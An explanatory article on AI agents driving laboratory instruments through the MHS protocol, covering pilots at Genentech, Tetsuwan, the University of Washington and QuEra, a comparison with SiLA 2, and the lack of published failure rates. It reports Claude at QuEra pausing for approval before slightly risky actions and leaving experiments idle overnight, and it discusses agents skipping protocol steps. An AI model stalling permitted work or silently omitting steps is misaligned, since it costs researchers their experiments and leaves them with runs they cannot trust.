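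Retrying after an error message can harm a sample on a real robot, because each attempt changes the liquid. In a simulator, a failed attempt has no lasting effect, so retrying is usually a good response. Device limits give little protection against this harm, because even a gentle pipetting stroke within the permitted range can make the sample worse. Limiting the number of retries per well would help more.

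Genentech turned the lesson into reusable instructions for later runs. These should specify which liquids they apply to. "Mix less" is good advice for a foaming protein solution, but a dilution series needs thorough mixing at every step, and an agent that applied the advice there could leave out necessary mixing.

Tetsuwan Scientific, which makes laboratory automation software, had a similar problem while using qPCR to study pollution in a California creek. Its protocols don't name particular machines. If a protocol calls for five minutes in a centrifuge, the software searches the network for a suitable one. When a camera detected bubbles in a tube of master mix, the software looked for a device that could remove them and proposed a centrifuge.

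*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that in Anthropic's account of what happened next, the agent found the centrifuge and sent it commands. Tetsuwan's own report adds that the system sealed the plate and asked a person over Slack to carry it to the centrifuge and later bring it back. The recovery worked, but it wouldn't have worked overnight with nobody in the building.

A recovery also adds steps that weren't in the original protocol, and the agent can leave those out too. For example, once the plate has a seal, something has to remove it before the robot can pipette again. The one incomplete PRISM workflow that passed simulation was missing a step to peel off a seal.

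Tetsuwan also used MHS to study pipetting precision, in 9,143 dispenses under 1,508 conditions. About a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edge of the plate rather than from pipetting. The company responded by changing the experiment, for example by randomising the order of the dispenses. An agent told only to reduce the variation could have used up many plates adjusting a pipette that was working properly.

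### Watching a PCR run

At the University of Washington, doctoral student Zihao Song connected six instruments in under a week. In one application, the agent watches the fluorescence curves of a qPCR reaction as it runs and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent ends the reaction and has the instrument hold the plate at 4 °C. Anthropic's one-sentence summary describes the agent as halting the procedure "at the right moment" and doesn't mention that the researcher makes the decision.

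An agent with access to these curves could notice some missing liquids during the run. If the positive control in the eight-well example normally crosses the threshold at cycle 25 but hasn't by cycle 30, the agent could stop the run and ask someone to look at the plate. That would catch a plate with no master mix, or no liquid at all, ten cycles before the run ends.

The problem might be detectable even sooner, in the first cycle. Many commercial master mixes contain a reference dye that glows steadily from the start, whether or not any copying occurs, so a well without master mix would lack that glow. The dye would also distinguish a complete no-template control from an empty one.

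Neither check would detect missing sample DNA, because the positive control and the reference dye would both look normal. No one has published a test of Song's agent on plates with empty wells, since its task was to find a good time to stop a working reaction.

### The older standard, SiLA 2

Laboratories already had an open standard for communicating with instruments. SiLA 2 dates from 2018, and noze found that developers were still updating it in August 2026. Like MHS, it gives each instrument a machine-readable description of its functions and lets other software find the instrument on the network. The software using SiLA 2 is usually an orchestrator that follows a workflow written in advance.

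MHS differs from SiLA 2 mainly in that its descriptions are written for a language model and include physical facts and safety limits the model wouldn't otherwise have. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports a stronger criticism, that SiLA 2 can't express safety limits or reserve a device for one user. The critics are developing a competing protocol, so their assessment isn't neutral, and nobody has published a direct comparison of SiLA 2 with MHS. The choice of standard may matter little for missing reagents, because either could carry a valid command to heat an empty plate.

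### Adaptation and failure rates

The developers' main argument for MHS is practical. Alek Kemeny of Anthropic, quoted by R&D World, says the company repeatedly found there was no "common way to connect a model to physical equipment". Song estimates that designing a protein on a computer can cost about one cent, while testing it at the bench costs about $100 and takes a week of work. Cheaper connections between instruments would let smaller laboratories automate some of that testing.

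There is also a good case for having an agent watch the run. A fixed script can respond to a bubble only if its author expected one. Some automated laboratories stop when something jams and wait for a person to fix it. Carnegie Mellon's dose-response experiments ran about three times faster with MHS, and the agent corrected a poor concentration range without waiting for anyone. It is fairer to compare the agent with a laboratory's current practice, which includes tired people changing plates at 4 a.m., than with a perfect operator.

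These pilots show what an agent can do, but they don't show how often it fails. The accounts of the four liquid-handling projects describe particular recoveries and mistakes. They don't give the number of runs attempted, the share that needed human help, or the number of faults that went unnoticed. Anthropic also selected the partners, and projects that went badly are less likely to appear in an announcement.

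A pilot outside biology did produce a failure rate. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, used Claude and MHS to write a program that restores a laser to its correct frequency after a disturbance. The company ran 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance, and the program failed in 5 of the 700, or 0.7%. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.5% at 95% confidence for the same mix of disturbances.

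This result is strong partly because the program could check whether it had succeeded. It reported a recovery only if two separate signals confirmed that the laser was stable and at the right wavelength. An OT-2 has no such signal for the contents of a well. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* reports that the finished program ran without a language model making decisions. The 99.3% therefore measures the performance of a script that an agent wrote, not of an agent adapting during a run.

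Using an agent to develop a script and then running the script without the agent may suit routine laboratory work too. Engineers can read the script, test it and keep it unchanged. A step missing from the script will be missing on every run, which makes it easier to find than a step an agent skips only occasionally.

During development at QuEra, Claude often stopped to ask for approval before actions it considered slightly risky, which left some experiments idle all night. The company preferred this to an agent that was too bold. In biology, though, a long pause can ruin an experiment, for example if cells need fresh medium.

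Liquid handling needs a trial like QuEra's in which the faults are missing steps. Researchers could delete one transfer from each of a few hundred runs, mix these with complete runs, and measure the wells independently. They would count how many omissions the agent noticed before heating began and how often it stopped a complete run.
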